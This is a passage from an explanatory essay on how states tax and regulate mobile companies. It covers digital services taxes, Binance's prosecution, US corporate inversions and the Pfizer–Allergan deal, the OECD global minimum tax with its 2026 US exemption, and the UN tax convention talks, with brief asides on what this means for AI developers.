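Under market-access rules, a company must meet a country's standards to sell there, wherever it is based, so moving its headquarters doesn't exempt its sales. Food, drug and car safety laws have long worked this way, and the EU's AI Act treats some foreign providers similarly.

Corporate tax works differently, because a country can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office, factory or other fixed presence there. KPMG (2026) reports that experts at a European Parliament workshop in June 2026 called this a mismatch, because large digital companies can earn substantial revenue in countries where they have almost no physical presence.

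Several governments have responded with digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue that large digital companies earn from users in a country, for example through advertising. They apply whether or not the company has a physical presence there, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*. Euronews (2026) lists France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and Turkey among the countries with such taxes. Italy and Spain charge 3%, and Austria charges 5% on advertising. The usual methods of profit shifting do not reduce the tax, because a company that assigns its algorithm to Bermuda still has its users in Italy.

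A serious drawback of taxing revenue is that it takes a larger share of profit from less profitable companies. A 3% tax on €1 billion of revenue is €30 million, which is 7.5% of profit for a company with a 40% profit margin but 30% for one with a 10% margin. Companies may also pass the tax on to advertisers and sellers, and according to EconoFact, it is unresolved who ultimately pays.

Digital services taxes have so far raised modest sums compared with what governments lose to profit shifting. Italy collected $720 million in 2025, Spain $463 million and Austria $155 million, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, a US technology industry group that opposes these taxes.

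Countries could also tax profits where sales occur, using a formula to divide a group's worldwide profit among them. If the formula used only sales, and a group with $1 billion of profit made 20% of its sales in France, France could tax $200 million, regardless of which affiliate owned the patents. Gidron and colleagues think a formula might make profit shifting harder, depending on its details. A more limited proposal, Pillar One, would have the largest multinationals pay part of their tax where their consumers are. More than 140 countries have negotiated over it, but the Tax Foundation reports that they have not reached an agreement that would replace digital services taxes.

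The United States objects that these taxes fall mainly on American companies. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that on 26 June 2026, three days after the workshop in the European Parliament, President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes one. It was unclear how he would do this. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court had struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February. Still, the threat shows a weakness in taxes based on customers. Italy can tax access to Italian users, but Italian exporters need American buyers, and a company's home government can use that dependence to protect the company.

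### The case of Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, tried to operate without a home country. Its founder, the Canadian Changpeng Zhao, started it in Hong Kong in 2017 and moved it weeks later when China banned cryptocurrency trading. "Wherever I sit is going to be the Binance office," he said in 2020 (quoted in Weiss, 2025, *Binance has been proudly nomadic for years*). The company long argued that US law did not apply to it because it had no US headquarters, according to WHDH, a Boston television station.

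More of Binance's customers came from the United States than from any other country. In 2019 Binance announced that it would block them and opened a separate American exchange. Privately, it worked to keep its biggest American traders. Staff helped them open new accounts in the name of offshore companies, and phoned some to encourage them to submit information suggesting they lived elsewhere. American users brought in more than $1.6 billion in profit between August 2017 and October 2022. These details come from court documents that the Justice Department summarized in *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*.

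In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, about 2.7 times its profit from American users, and to accept an independent monitor for three years. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering and resigned as chief executive. The deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, told crypto companies that "if you serve U.S. customers, you must obey U.S. law".

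The Binance case is good evidence that a company can fall under a country's law without being based there. But the case took six years, and in that time Binance became the largest exchange in the world, partly by breaking the law. The case also depended on Binance wanting American customers. If the company had really blocked them in 2019, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case about the years that followed.

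A country with a firm hold on a company may still choose not to use it. Political support for Zhao's prosecution did not last, and Trump pardoned him in October 2025, about a year after he left prison in September 2024. The White House press secretary said that the Biden administration had prosecuted him "in their war on cryptocurrency" (Weiss, 2025). Binance and Zhao had supported the launch of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that has made the Trump family hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump pardons Changpeng Zhao*.

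Binance has since moved towards a fixed base. It appointed its first board of directors in April 2024, and in December 2025 it announced three licences from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own courts. Richard Teng, its co-chief executive, would not call Abu Dhabi the headquarters but said the global platform would be regulated there.

Less than a year later, on 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the company, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and it needed those courts. Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*, reports that a judge in the zone froze up to $6.5 billion in assets linked to the thieves, whom nobody had yet identified. Binance's lawyers can serve the order through the blockchain, the shared public record of transactions, and other exchanges receive a running list of 26,000 suspect addresses. Some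 crypto businesses cannot return frozen funds without a formal order of this kind. The FBI had by then seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion, about a fifth of the total. Binance had once avoided being under any state's authority, but it was now relying on two governments to recover its money.

### Which anchors AI companies share

A company that develops leading AI models is tied to large markets in every way listed. It sells to businesses and consumers in large, rich markets, and it needs researchers who are scarce and can choose where they live. It depends on suppliers of accelerators and electricity, and it must raise enormous sums from investors. It also needs courts that will punish anyone who steals its model weights. Governments can easily find and seize the data centres it uses, although it often rents them, in which case the owner would bear part of the loss. Assigning the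 weights to an Irish affiliate might lower its tax bill, but American and European regulators would have as much power over it as before.

A company that only runs AI copies is less tied to large markets. Some developers publish their weights, and a firm that downloads them needs no research staff and far less capital. It also has no secret weights that it needs courts to protect. It still needs accelerators, which it can rent by the hour, and paying customers. If those customers are in the United States or Europe, the firm is in much the same position as Binance in 2019. If it sells only in countries with light rules, regulators in large markets can't cut off its access to customers and would have to put pressure on whoever rents it the machines or handles its payments.

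## Why did US firms stop moving their legal home abroad?

A company can move its legal home abroad while keeping its customers, researchers and factories in the United States. It does this through a corporate inversion, a deal that puts a new foreign parent above the existing American firm. The engineering company McDermott International carried out the first known inversion in 1983, moving its tax residence from Texas to Panama while keeping its headquarters in Houston. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) counts 60 completed inversions by the end of 2015. The largest planned deals collapsed between 2014 and 2016, after the US Treasury changed the rules and before Congress cut the corporate tax rate.

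### What an inversion changed

How US tax law treats a corporate group depends on where its parent company is registered. An inversion moves that registration abroad and often changes little else. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, says that the firms that moved to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands around 2000 typically kept their headquarters in the United States and did not systematically shift jobs or capital abroad.

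Before 2018, moving a firm's legal home abroad saved tax in three ways. First, a group with an American parent owed US tax at 35% on its foreign profits, less a credit for foreign tax, while a group with a foreign parent generally did not. For example, an American group that earned $100 million in Ireland and paid 12.5% tax there owed the United States another $22.5 million when it brought the money home. A group with an Irish parent could put new foreign business directly under that parent and never owe the extra US tax.

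Second, companies had built up large foreign profits on which they had deferred US tax. Pfizer alone had $73 billion in such profits by 2012. After an inversion, a foreign subsidiary could lend this cash directly to the new foreign parent, which could use it to pay shareholders. Tax lawyers call this a "hopscotch" loan because the money skips over the American company between them.

The third saving came from loans within the group. If the new parent lent its American subsidiary $1 billion at 5%, deducting the interest would save the subsidiary $17.5 million a year in US tax, while the parent would pay perhaps $6 million in tax on it at a 12.5% rate. A group with an American parent gained much less from such loans, because it could not defer US tax on most interest.

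The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the combined worldwide tax of 26 profitable companies that inverted between 1994 and 2014 fell from an average of 29% of earnings in the year before the inversion to 18% in the year after. The average saving was about $45 million per company, but results varied widely, and seven of the companies had a higher tax expense afterwards. Inverting also meant that shareholders usually owed capital gains tax when they exchanged their old shares for new ones, and the company could lose government contracts.

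### The 60% and 80% tests

In the early deals, a company set up a subsidiary in a place like Bermuda and then arranged for the subsidiary to acquire it. The same shareholders owned the same business under a new parent. Congress ended these "naked" inversions in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Code's *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*. It applies to deals completed after 4 March 2003 and depends on how much of the new parent belongs to the American firm's former shareholders:

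- At 80% or more, the new parent counts as an American company for tax, wherever it is registered.
- From 60% up to 80%, it counts as foreign, but the American firm loses some of the tax benefits. For ten years, for example, it cannot use past losses to avoid tax when it transfers assets to its new foreign relatives.
- Below 60%, section 7874 does not apply.

Groups with substantial business in the new home country are exempt. Since 2012 the Treasury has required at least a quarter of a group's staff, payroll, tangible assets and income to be there, a threshold few large American companies could meet in Ireland.

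Most firms that wanted to invert therefore had to merge with a large enough foreign company. Suppose an American company worth $100 billion merges with a foreign one under a new Irish parent, and each company's shareholders receive shares in the parent in proportion to their company's value.

| Value of the foreign partner | Former US shareholders' stake | Status of the Irish parent for US tax |
|---|---|---|
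| $20 billion | 83% | American |
| $40 billion | 71% | Foreign, with restrictions |
| $80 billion | 56% | Foreign, without restrictions |

For a merger to get below 80%, the partner must be worth more than a quarter as much as the American firm. To get below 60%, it must be worth more than two-thirds as much. These thresholds could give a buyer a reason to overpay. When rumours of a merger between Pfizer and the drugmaker Allergan began, Fortune (2015) calculated that Pfizer, worth about $220 billion, would have to value Allergan at $147 billion or more to get below 60%, while the stock market valued it at $120 billion.

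### The Treasury's rules of 2014 and 2015

Inversions resumed in 2005, this time mostly through mergers, and the firms involved grew larger. In the first nine months of 2014, ten companies with combined assets of about $300 billion announced that they were considering inverting. That was more than the total for the 48 companies that had inverted in the previous two decades.

Congress did not act, but section 7874 let the Treasury write regulations that "treat stock as not stock". This unusual power allowed the Treasury to change how the ownership percentage was calculated without a new law. In September 2014 it announced that it would disregard some of the foreign partner's shares if more than half of the partner's value was in passive assets such as bank deposits. It would also ignore large dividends that an American firm had paid before the merger to make itself look smaller. A separate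 rule made hopscotch loans taxable.

Only four of the ten companies completed their inversions. The drugmaker AbbVie cancelled its purchase of Shire, while Burger King went ahead with its merger with the Canadian chain Tim Hortons. At least two of the deals failed for reasons other than the Treasury's new rules. Pfizer's attempt to buy the British company AstraZeneca failed because the companies could not agree. In August, before the rules came out, the pharmacy chain Walgreens gave up its plan to move to Switzerland, citing public and political pressure.

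In November 2015 the Treasury made it harder for merging firms to put their parent company in a country where neither was based. It also extended the rule on passive assets to any assets added to the foreign partner to inflate its size. Marples and Gravelle think this round had less effect than the first. Companies could still avoid the restrictions by finding a partner large enough to bring their shareholders' stake below 60%.

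### Pfizer and Allergan

Later that month Pfizer announced that it would merge with Allergan, which had its legal home in Ireland, in a deal worth about $160 billion. Pfizer (2015) expected its shareholders to own 56% of the combined company and Allergan's to own 44%. The new parent company would be Irish, but the group would run its operations from New York, and all 11 of Pfizer's directors would sit on the 15-member board.

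Allergan had become large enough by buying American companies. It began as Watson Pharmaceuticals, a small maker of generic drugs in New Jersey, according to Gulf Times' *Pfizer Allergan deal faces risk*. Watson took the name Actavis from a company it bought in 2012, and moved its tax address abroad in 2013 by merging with Warner Chilcott. It then bought Forest Laboratories and the American company Allergan, largely with its own shares, and each purchase made it a bigger partner for the next American company that wanted to leave.

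On 4 April 2016 the Treasury stopped counting this kind of growth. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2016), the ownership test would now exclude shares the foreign company had issued to buy American firms in the three years before the latest deal was signed. In an example from Mondaq, a legal commentary website, a foreign company worth $100 issues another $100 of shares to buy two American firms, then $150 of shares to buy a third. Under the old rule, the third firm's shareholders own $150 out of $350, or 43%. Under the new rule, the shares issued for the first two purchases are excluded, so the stake counts as $150 out of $250, or 60%.

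The same calculation for Pfizer depended on which of Allergan's earlier deals were excluded. Credit Suisse analysts estimated that Allergan's 44% would shrink to a third without the Allergan takeover, and to 19% without the Warner Chilcott deal as well, according to *Wall Street Is Betting the Pfizer-Allergan Deal Won’t Happen* (Wieczner, 2016). With both deals excluded, only about 13 of every 44 Allergan shares would count, so Pfizer's shareholders would count as owning 56 out of 69 shares, or 81%, and the Irish parent would be American for tax. The campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness put Pfizer's share at about 70%. At that level, the parent would have remained foreign but faced the restrictions that Pfizer had arranged to avoid, including those on its foreign cash.

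Pfizer and Allergan ended the merger on 6 April, two days after the Treasury's announcement. Pfizer (2016) attributed the decision to the Treasury's action, which the companies considered an "Adverse Tax Law Change" under their agreement. Pfizer paid Allergan $150 million for its expenses. This is the clearest evidence that the rules could stop a deal, because nothing else about the merger had changed that week. The share-counting rule may not have been the only reason, because the Treasury proposed limits on loans from foreign parents the day it announced that rule.

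### The court ruling and the final rules

The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the April 2016 rule in court. The Treasury had put the rule into effect immediately as a temporary regulation and published the same text as a proposal for public comment. In September 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2017) set the temporary regulation aside because the government should have invited comments before putting it into effect. The plaintiffs did not win on any of their other claims.

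The government appealed that November, according to National Law Review's *Government Appeals Defeat in Anti-Inversion Regulation Case* (2017). In July 2018 it issued final regulations with only minor changes, according to Marples and Gravelle. The rule that the court found unlawful had stopped the largest inversion anyone had proposed, between Pfizer and Allergan, almost 18 months before the ruling.

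### The rules or the tax cut?

In December 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, with effect from 2018. The cut made an American legal home less expensive, so it is a rival explanation for the end of inversions. The Congressional Budget Office's counts, which include mergers that left the former US shareholders with more than half of the new company, stop just before it:

| Period | Completed inversions |
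|---|---|
| 1983 | 1 |
| 1984–1993 | 0 |
| 1994–2013 | 48 |
| 2014 | 4 |
| 2015 | 7 |
| 2016 | At least 6 |

Seven inversions were completed in 2015, equalling the record set in 2012, although Reuters' *Tax inversion deals saved U.S. companies $45 million on average* (2017) describes the wave of inversions as largely over that year. The rules did much more to stop very large deals than smaller ones.

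The money involved did fall before the tax cut. Investors from Ireland spent $176 billion acquiring American businesses in 2015, $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017, according to figures that Marples and Gravelle cite. A few huge deals can distort such figures. Actavis's takeover of Allergan, which Fortune (2016) valued at $66 billion, could explain more than a third of the 2015 total. Some of the fall in 2017 may also have come from companies waiting for the tax cut. Pfizer's chief executive said in the summer of 2017 that tax reform was delaying big deals.

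The rate cut cannot fully explain what happened after 2017 either. The new 21% rate is still well above Ireland's 12.5%, and Marples and Gravelle point out that a cut would remove the incentive completely only if it matched the lowest rate available, which may be zero. The 2017 law also reduced the other two savings. It imposed a one-off tax of 8% or 15.5% on profits that companies had kept abroad, so inverting no longer offered a way to bring them home untaxed, and it tightened the limits on interest deductions. As a penalty, a company that inverts within ten years of the law, before late December 2027, has its one-off tax recalculated at 35% and must pay the difference.

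The Treasury's rules probably ended the giant deals, and the 2017 law probably weakened the reasons for attempting new ones. In September 2017, with all the Treasury's rules in place, the Congressional Budget Office still expected more inversions, but Marples and Gravelle could find few that had followed by June 2021. The insurer Assurant changed a planned merger in January 2018 to keep its headquarters in the United States. Dana, a car-parts maker in Ohio, planned to move to Britain through a merger that would have left its shareholders with less than 60% of the combined company, but the deal fell through. Some companies that had already left were reportedly considering a return.

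Stopping inversions did not always keep companies American. Foreign corporations later bought three of the six companies that cancelled their 2014 inversion plans. A takeover has a similar effect on tax, and the Congressional Budget Office considers it more likely than an inversion to move real business activity out of the country.

### Nationality by substance

Section 7874 shows that a state does not have to accept a company's registration as proof of its nationality. The United States can tax a parent company as American, even if Ireland regards it as Irish, because its owners are largely the people who owned the American firm before. The United States did not need Ireland's agreement because it already had authority over the American subsidiary and could collect the tax there.

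The ownership test applies only when a foreign company takes over an American one. Founders who register their parent company in the Cayman Islands from the start therefore avoid it, even if they run the business from California. Several bills in Congress and President Biden's 2021 budget proposal would have covered many such companies by treating a foreign corporation as American if its managers ran it from the United States. The proposals would also have lowered the test's 80% threshold to 50%.

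Companies can also avoid a test based on where they are managed, as the Double Irish showed. Ireland responded by adding a test based on registration. The United States already had a registration test and added one based on ownership. Companies find it harder to escape when meeting either test makes them nationals. An AI developer that put an Irish parent above its Californian company would face the same ownership test as Pfizer, wherever its copies ran. An uncontrolled copy has no shareholders, so the state would need some other ground for claiming jurisdiction over it.

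## Has coordinated corporate taxation worked?

The United States could stop inversions largely on its own, but profit shifting is harder for one country to stop. If Germany blocks royalties to Bermuda, a group can send them through another country first, and a government that is stricter than its neighbours risks losing investment to them. Since 2012 governments have therefore tried to act together. Their main achievement is a 15% minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals, which began in 2024. It has raised tens of billions of euros, but American groups won an exemption from much of it in 2026. It is not yet clear how much the tax has reduced profit shifting.

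### From the OECD plan to the minimum tax

In June 2012 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, said countries needed to prevent profit shifting and backed the OECD's work on it. The OECD published a 15-point plan in 2015, and most high-tax countries began carrying it out the next year. According to Gidron and colleagues, the plan was mainly meant to strengthen enforcement of the arm's-length principle. It set no minimum tax rate, so a multinational that could defend its transfer prices still gained by booking profit in a country with a rate near zero. The OECD predicted at the time that the measures would make such tax planning "ineffective".

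The plan created a lasting requirement for large groups to report their profits and taxes country by country. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) reviews how 142 jurisdictions apply it. A German inspector can now see when a group books €500 million in Bermuda without any staff there, and pick that group for an audit. The inspector must still work out what the Bermuda company's patents are worth.

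In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on two further reforms. The first, Pillar One, would give a larger share of the tax to the countries where customers are, and it has stalled. The second, Pillar Two, is the minimum tax. The EU adopted a directive on it in late 2022, and Britain legislated in 2023. EU members, Britain, Japan and Indonesia were among the first to apply it, in 2024. More than 60 countries and territories have now implemented the rules, according to the Reuters journalist Leigh Thomas. The tax began twelve years after the G20's statement, and a delay that long would matter far more for software that can relocate in minutes.

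### How the minimum tax works

The tax covers multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in at least two of the last four years, as *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) explains. Countries can still offer smaller groups a low rate. Ireland, for example, keeps its 12.5% rate for smaller groups and charges large ones 15%.

A covered group works out its effective tax rate separately for each country, so high taxes in Germany do not make up for low taxes in Bermuda. For Ireland, say, it adds up the profits of all its companies there, using figures from its financial accounts with some adjustments, and divides the tax on those profits by the total.

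If the effective rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up. It can first subtract an allowance from its profit, equal to a percentage of its payroll and tangible assets in that country, so that the tax falls mainly on profits with little activity behind them. The percentages shrink over time. The calculation is

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − allowance).

The drug company from the earlier example sold its patent to an affiliate in a country with a 5% tax rate. The affiliate receives $150 million a year in royalties and has a small office. A factory in the same country, for comparison, makes the same profit. Suppose the allowance is 5% of payroll plus 5% of tangible assets.

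| Each year | Patent company | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $150 million | $150 million |
| Local tax at 5% | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Payroll | $4 million | $400 million |
| Tangible assets | $6 million | $600 million |
| Allowance | $0.5 million | $50 million |
| Profit subject to top-up | $149.5 million | $100 million |
| Top-up tax at 10% | $14.95 million | $10 million |
| Total tax as a share of profit | 15.0% | 11.7% |

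The minimum tax halves the group's annual saving from the patent sale, from $30 million to about $15 million. It also makes the scheme harder to set up profitably. At a sale price of $300 million, the group's overall gain falls from about $109 million to about $17 million. The minimum tax therefore removes much, but not all, of the reward for shifting profit out of a country with a 25% rate.

Three kinds of charge can collect the top-up, as the law firm Mayer Brown sets out:

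1. The country where the group books the low-taxed profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not, the country of the group's parent company can collect it under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If the parent's country does not either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule", each taking a share.

### Why havens now collect the tax themselves

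Unlike many earlier measures against tax havens, the minimum tax does not need the haven's cooperation. If Guernsey leaves a German group's profits untaxed, Germany can charge the German parent 15% on them. The group pays the same amount as if Guernsey had charged the tax, so a zero rate no longer attracts it. If Guernsey refuses to adopt the tax, the revenue goes to Germany instead.

Several havens now levy the top-up tax themselves. Guernsey expects about £250 million from the first three years of the tax, more than double its earlier estimate of £120 million, according to Guernsey Press' *Company tax receipts expected to far exceed early estimates* (2026). Ireland expects €5 billion from its top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

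Charles Parkinson, Guernsey's treasury lead, told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals there were relocating because of the tax (quoted in Speck, 2026, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*). But he expects receipts to fall after two or three years as businesses adapt. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax in the days of the Double Irish, now has one. Its number of exempted companies, which mainly do business abroad, fell below 10,000 in late 2025 for the first time in at least six years (Kent, 2026, *Exempt company numbers drop as tax kicks in*). The timing suggests a link, but Bermuda's tax applies only to large groups, so many of the closures may have had other causes.

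The countries that lost the profit may gain little. In the drug example, if the haven adopts a domestic top-up tax, it collects the extra $14.95 million a year. The high-tax country benefits only if the smaller tax saving leads the group to bring the patent back or not to move it.

Havens may also compete by offering tax incentives. The rules treat some incentives for real activity, such as research credits, more favourably than a low rate on royalties. A January 2026 package of changes went further by letting groups count certain incentives as tax paid, up to a cap based on payroll and tangible assets. Speck, a law professor at the University of Colorado, asks whether this will lead to another race to the bottom. If it does, countries would at least be competing for laboratories and factories, which are harder to move than patents.

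### The American exemption

The minimum tax can work without Bermuda's consent, but it was much harder to run without the consent of the United States, where many of the largest multinationals are based. President Trump withdrew American support by executive order in January 2025, objecting to "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". His administration also threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Congress considered higher taxes on foreign multinationals. In June 2025 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt American groups from two of the three charges. In January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD-led group that negotiates the rules adopted the exemption as part of a "side-by-side" package.

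Since the start of 2026, a group with an American parent can choose to owe nothing under the income inclusion rule or the undertaxed profits rule, wherever it operates. It must still pay domestic top-up taxes. It remains fully subject to the rules for 2024 and 2025 (EY, *Report on recent US international tax developments*, 2026).

The justification is that the United States already has minimum taxes of its own. To qualify for the exemption, a country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a 15% minimum tax on large companies' reported profits, and must also tax its companies' foreign income. Other countries can apply, but only the United States was listed as qualifying in January. It could lose the exemption if Congress repealed the minimum tax on reported profits or cut the corporate tax rate too far.

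The American rules on foreign income are looser in one important respect. They pool a group's profits from different countries, so an American group can use high taxes in one country to shelter profits in another. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 30% and another $100 million in a haven that charges nothing. Its average rate is 15%, so it would owe no top-up tax under a test based on the average. Under the country-by-country test, it would owe up to $15 million on the haven profits.

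The exemption also changes what a haven can offer. This table shows who collects the top-up on profits that a group books there:

| Haven's choice | German group | American group |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its domestic top-up tax | The haven | The haven |
| Drops its domestic top-up tax | Germany | Nobody, though US tax may apply |

Before 2026, other countries could have collected tax from the American group under the undertaxed profits rule. Now a haven can again give American groups a low rate if it drops its domestic top-up tax altogether. It cannot waive the tax for them alone, because the tax would then lose its qualified status under the international rules.

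But if Ireland dropped the tax, it would give up billions of euros a year, and its German-owned companies would pay the same amount to Germany instead. American groups might also gain less than they hoped. The United States has to give them credit for foreign top-up taxes, so a group that pays less in Ireland may owe more at home. The domestic taxes could therefore survive, although a haven where nearly all the large companies are American would have less to lose by dropping them.

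Mayer Brown raises the possibility that some foreign groups will "invert" into the United States to get the exemption, the reverse of what Pfizer attempted. The company at the top of the group has to be American, so putting an American company in the middle would not be enough.

### Profit shifting after 2015

Gidron and colleagues provide the longest record of whether these efforts have reduced profit shifting, but their figures stop in 2023, a year before the minimum tax began. The share of foreign profits that firms shifted to havens rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year from 1982 to 2015, when it reached 36%. On that trend, it would have passed 40% by 2023. Instead, it stayed at about 36% until 2019, fell to 31% from 2020 to 2022, and then rose to 34%. The dollar amount shifted still grew by 69%, because foreign profits grew even faster.

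American firms account for the whole fall in profit shifting since 2018. They shifted more than 50% of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023. Among firms based elsewhere, the share rose from 27% to 31%.

The researchers think the break in the trend suggests the reforms had an effect, but they stress that it does not prove cause. The earlier rise was very uneven, with more than half of it coming after 2010. If that jump came from a one-off change, such as large technology companies moving their intangible assets offshore, the rise might have ended without any new rules. The forecast of more than 40% would then be a poor guide to what would have happened without the reforms.

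Several reforms also arrived together, but the 2017 US tax law seems to have reduced profit shifting more than the OECD plan did. The plan applied to American and other firms alike, yet only American firms shifted less. The US law cut the country's tax rate, which reduced the reward for moving profit abroad. It also created a minimum tax on some foreign income and limited deductions for payments to low-tax countries. Tax rates seem to matter elsewhere too. Britain raised its corporate rate by five percentage points between 2015 and 2023, and its estimated losses to profit shifting rose from 18% to 23% of corporate tax revenue. Countries that cut their rates tended to see their losses fall, although this is only a correlation.

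Still, the American figures may be partly due to international pressure, which led Ireland to end the Double Irish. A US law and an Irish one could both have encouraged the same company to bring its patents home, and their effects cannot be separated using the global totals. Some firms may also have begun to adjust in 2021 and 2022 because they expected the minimum tax.

### The first year of the minimum tax

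*MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD study released in July 2026, provides more direct evidence. It compares multinationals just above the €750 million revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. The two groups are similar in size, so if only the larger firms start paying a higher rate, the tax is the likely reason.

Effective tax rates rose by 1.7 percentage points among the firms covered, and the study found no significant fall in their investment or employment. The OECD estimates from the change in rates that the tax raised between €79 billion and €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4% to 3.4% of corporate tax revenue worldwide.

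This study is better evidence than a trend line because it has a comparison group. It also uses accounts for whole corporate groups, which largely avoids the problem of missing data on haven subsidiaries that limits other research with Orbis. But firms near the threshold are small compared with Apple or Pfizer, and they may respond differently. A higher tax rate also does not show that firms shifted less profit, because they may have left it in the havens and paid the top-up tax there.

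Using a model, the OECD (2026) estimates that even with the American exemption, the minimum tax will reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% compared with a world without it, and raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. If those reductions applied to the $1,038 billion in shifted profits that Gidron and colleagues estimate for 2023, firms would still be shifting about $575 billion to $800 billion. The OECD helped design the tax and has an interest in its success, so independent estimates will be important when data for later years appear.

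Supporters can point to the higher tax rates, the revenue and the lack of visible job losses. Andrew Leahey of Drexel University, whom Speck quotes, argues that the test should be whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits, not whether offshore centres disappear. Early results suggest that multinationals are paying more. Whether they have less reason to shift profits depends on what the havens do with their new revenue and whether they keep their top-up taxes.

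Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the results poor. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), he points out that the tax raised about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. The first-year estimate of $90 billion to $124 billion looks less disappointing against a later projection of $155 billion to $192 billion a year, especially as that projection was for a tax in full operation.

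Michel also expects investment to fall later. He calculates that a 1.7-point rise in the effective tax rate will reduce investment by about 8%, a much stronger response than most studies find. The estimates of Suárez Serrato and the earlier review he cites would imply a fall of roughly 3% to 5%. But Michel is right that one year is too short to rule out an effect, since companies plan factories years ahead.

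He also argues that countries could have raised the same money without an international agreement, by taxing their own multinationals' foreign profits as the United States does. Tax rates rose most for groups whose home countries had adopted the income inclusion rule, which works this way. But a country that does this alone gives its companies a reason to move their legal home abroad. Under the shared rules, a group gains much less by leaving because other countries can collect the top-up if its new home does not.

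Critics on the other side think the exemption has weakened the tax too much. American firms accounted for about half of all shifted profit in 2015, so the two charges no longer apply to many of the companies that prompted the reform. Michel replies that these firms were already paying more under American law. In the OECD study, the estimated effect of the minimum tax was larger without American multinationals, which is some evidence that the tax had added little to their bills. But that evidence comes from 2024, when the rules still covered them and temporary reliefs reduced what they owed.

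Zorka Milin of the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, told the International Bar Association that the January package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. That seems fair, because other countries kept their domestic top-up taxes and avoided a conflict that might have ended the arrangement, but had to accept a weaker rule for the country with the most power to retaliate.

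### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries want to replace the OECD as the main place where governments agree tax rules, arguing that rich countries have too much influence there. In 2022, the African Group, a bloc of 54 states led on this issue by Nigeria, proposed a resolution that began negotiations at the United Nations, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026). By one estimate cited there, lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse by companies and wealthy individuals. Rich countries lose far more money, but their losses equal 9% of their public health budgets, compared with 49% in lower-income countries.

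The minimum tax does little about this complaint. If a mining company shifts profit from Zambia to Guernsey, the top-up tax normally goes to Guernsey or to the parent's home country. Zambia recovers no revenue unless the company changes where it books its profits.

Negotiators are working on a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and the other on tax disputes. They published full drafts in July 2026 and debated them in New York in August. A sixth session began in Nairobi on 30 November and is due to run until 10 December. Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the UN General Assembly in September 2027.

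The services protocol covers companies that earn money from customers in a country where they have no office. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments also want the convention to require its members to renegotiate older tax treaties that conflict with it. *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026), from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, puts the potential gain at $394 billion and criticises the EU and Britain for opposing a change that would benefit them.

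The drafts are much less ambitious than that figure suggests. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions complained that the convention still lacked provisions to ensure fair taxation of multinationals or deal with uncooperative jurisdictions. They also objected that both protocols relied heavily on transfer pricing and existing treaties. If the final text keeps that approach, tax inspectors will still struggle to value patents, a problem the OECD plan left unsolved.

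In Nairobi, governments disagreed about how firmly to bind each other. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, wanted to change the draft so that countries would "adopt" measures against harmful tax practices rather than only "explore" them. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change, according to the Tax Justice Network's running account of the talks, *UN tax convention* (2025). The draft does not require a country to end harmful practices it already has.

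The United States has said it will reject the outcome of the UN process, partly because that process can decide by vote, whereas the OECD seeks consensus. Britain, Japan and several other rich countries voted against the terms of reference. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that the OECD-led group has asked for a plan to continue its own work on the digital economy. Governments may therefore end up with two competing sets of proposals.

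Voting lets a majority finish a treaty over American objections, but the treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it. Havens and the United States could stay out. Members could still tax what their own residents pay to foreign companies, since those payments start within their territory. They would then face the same risk of American tariffs as the countries that already tax digital services.

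## How did Swiss banking secrecy end?

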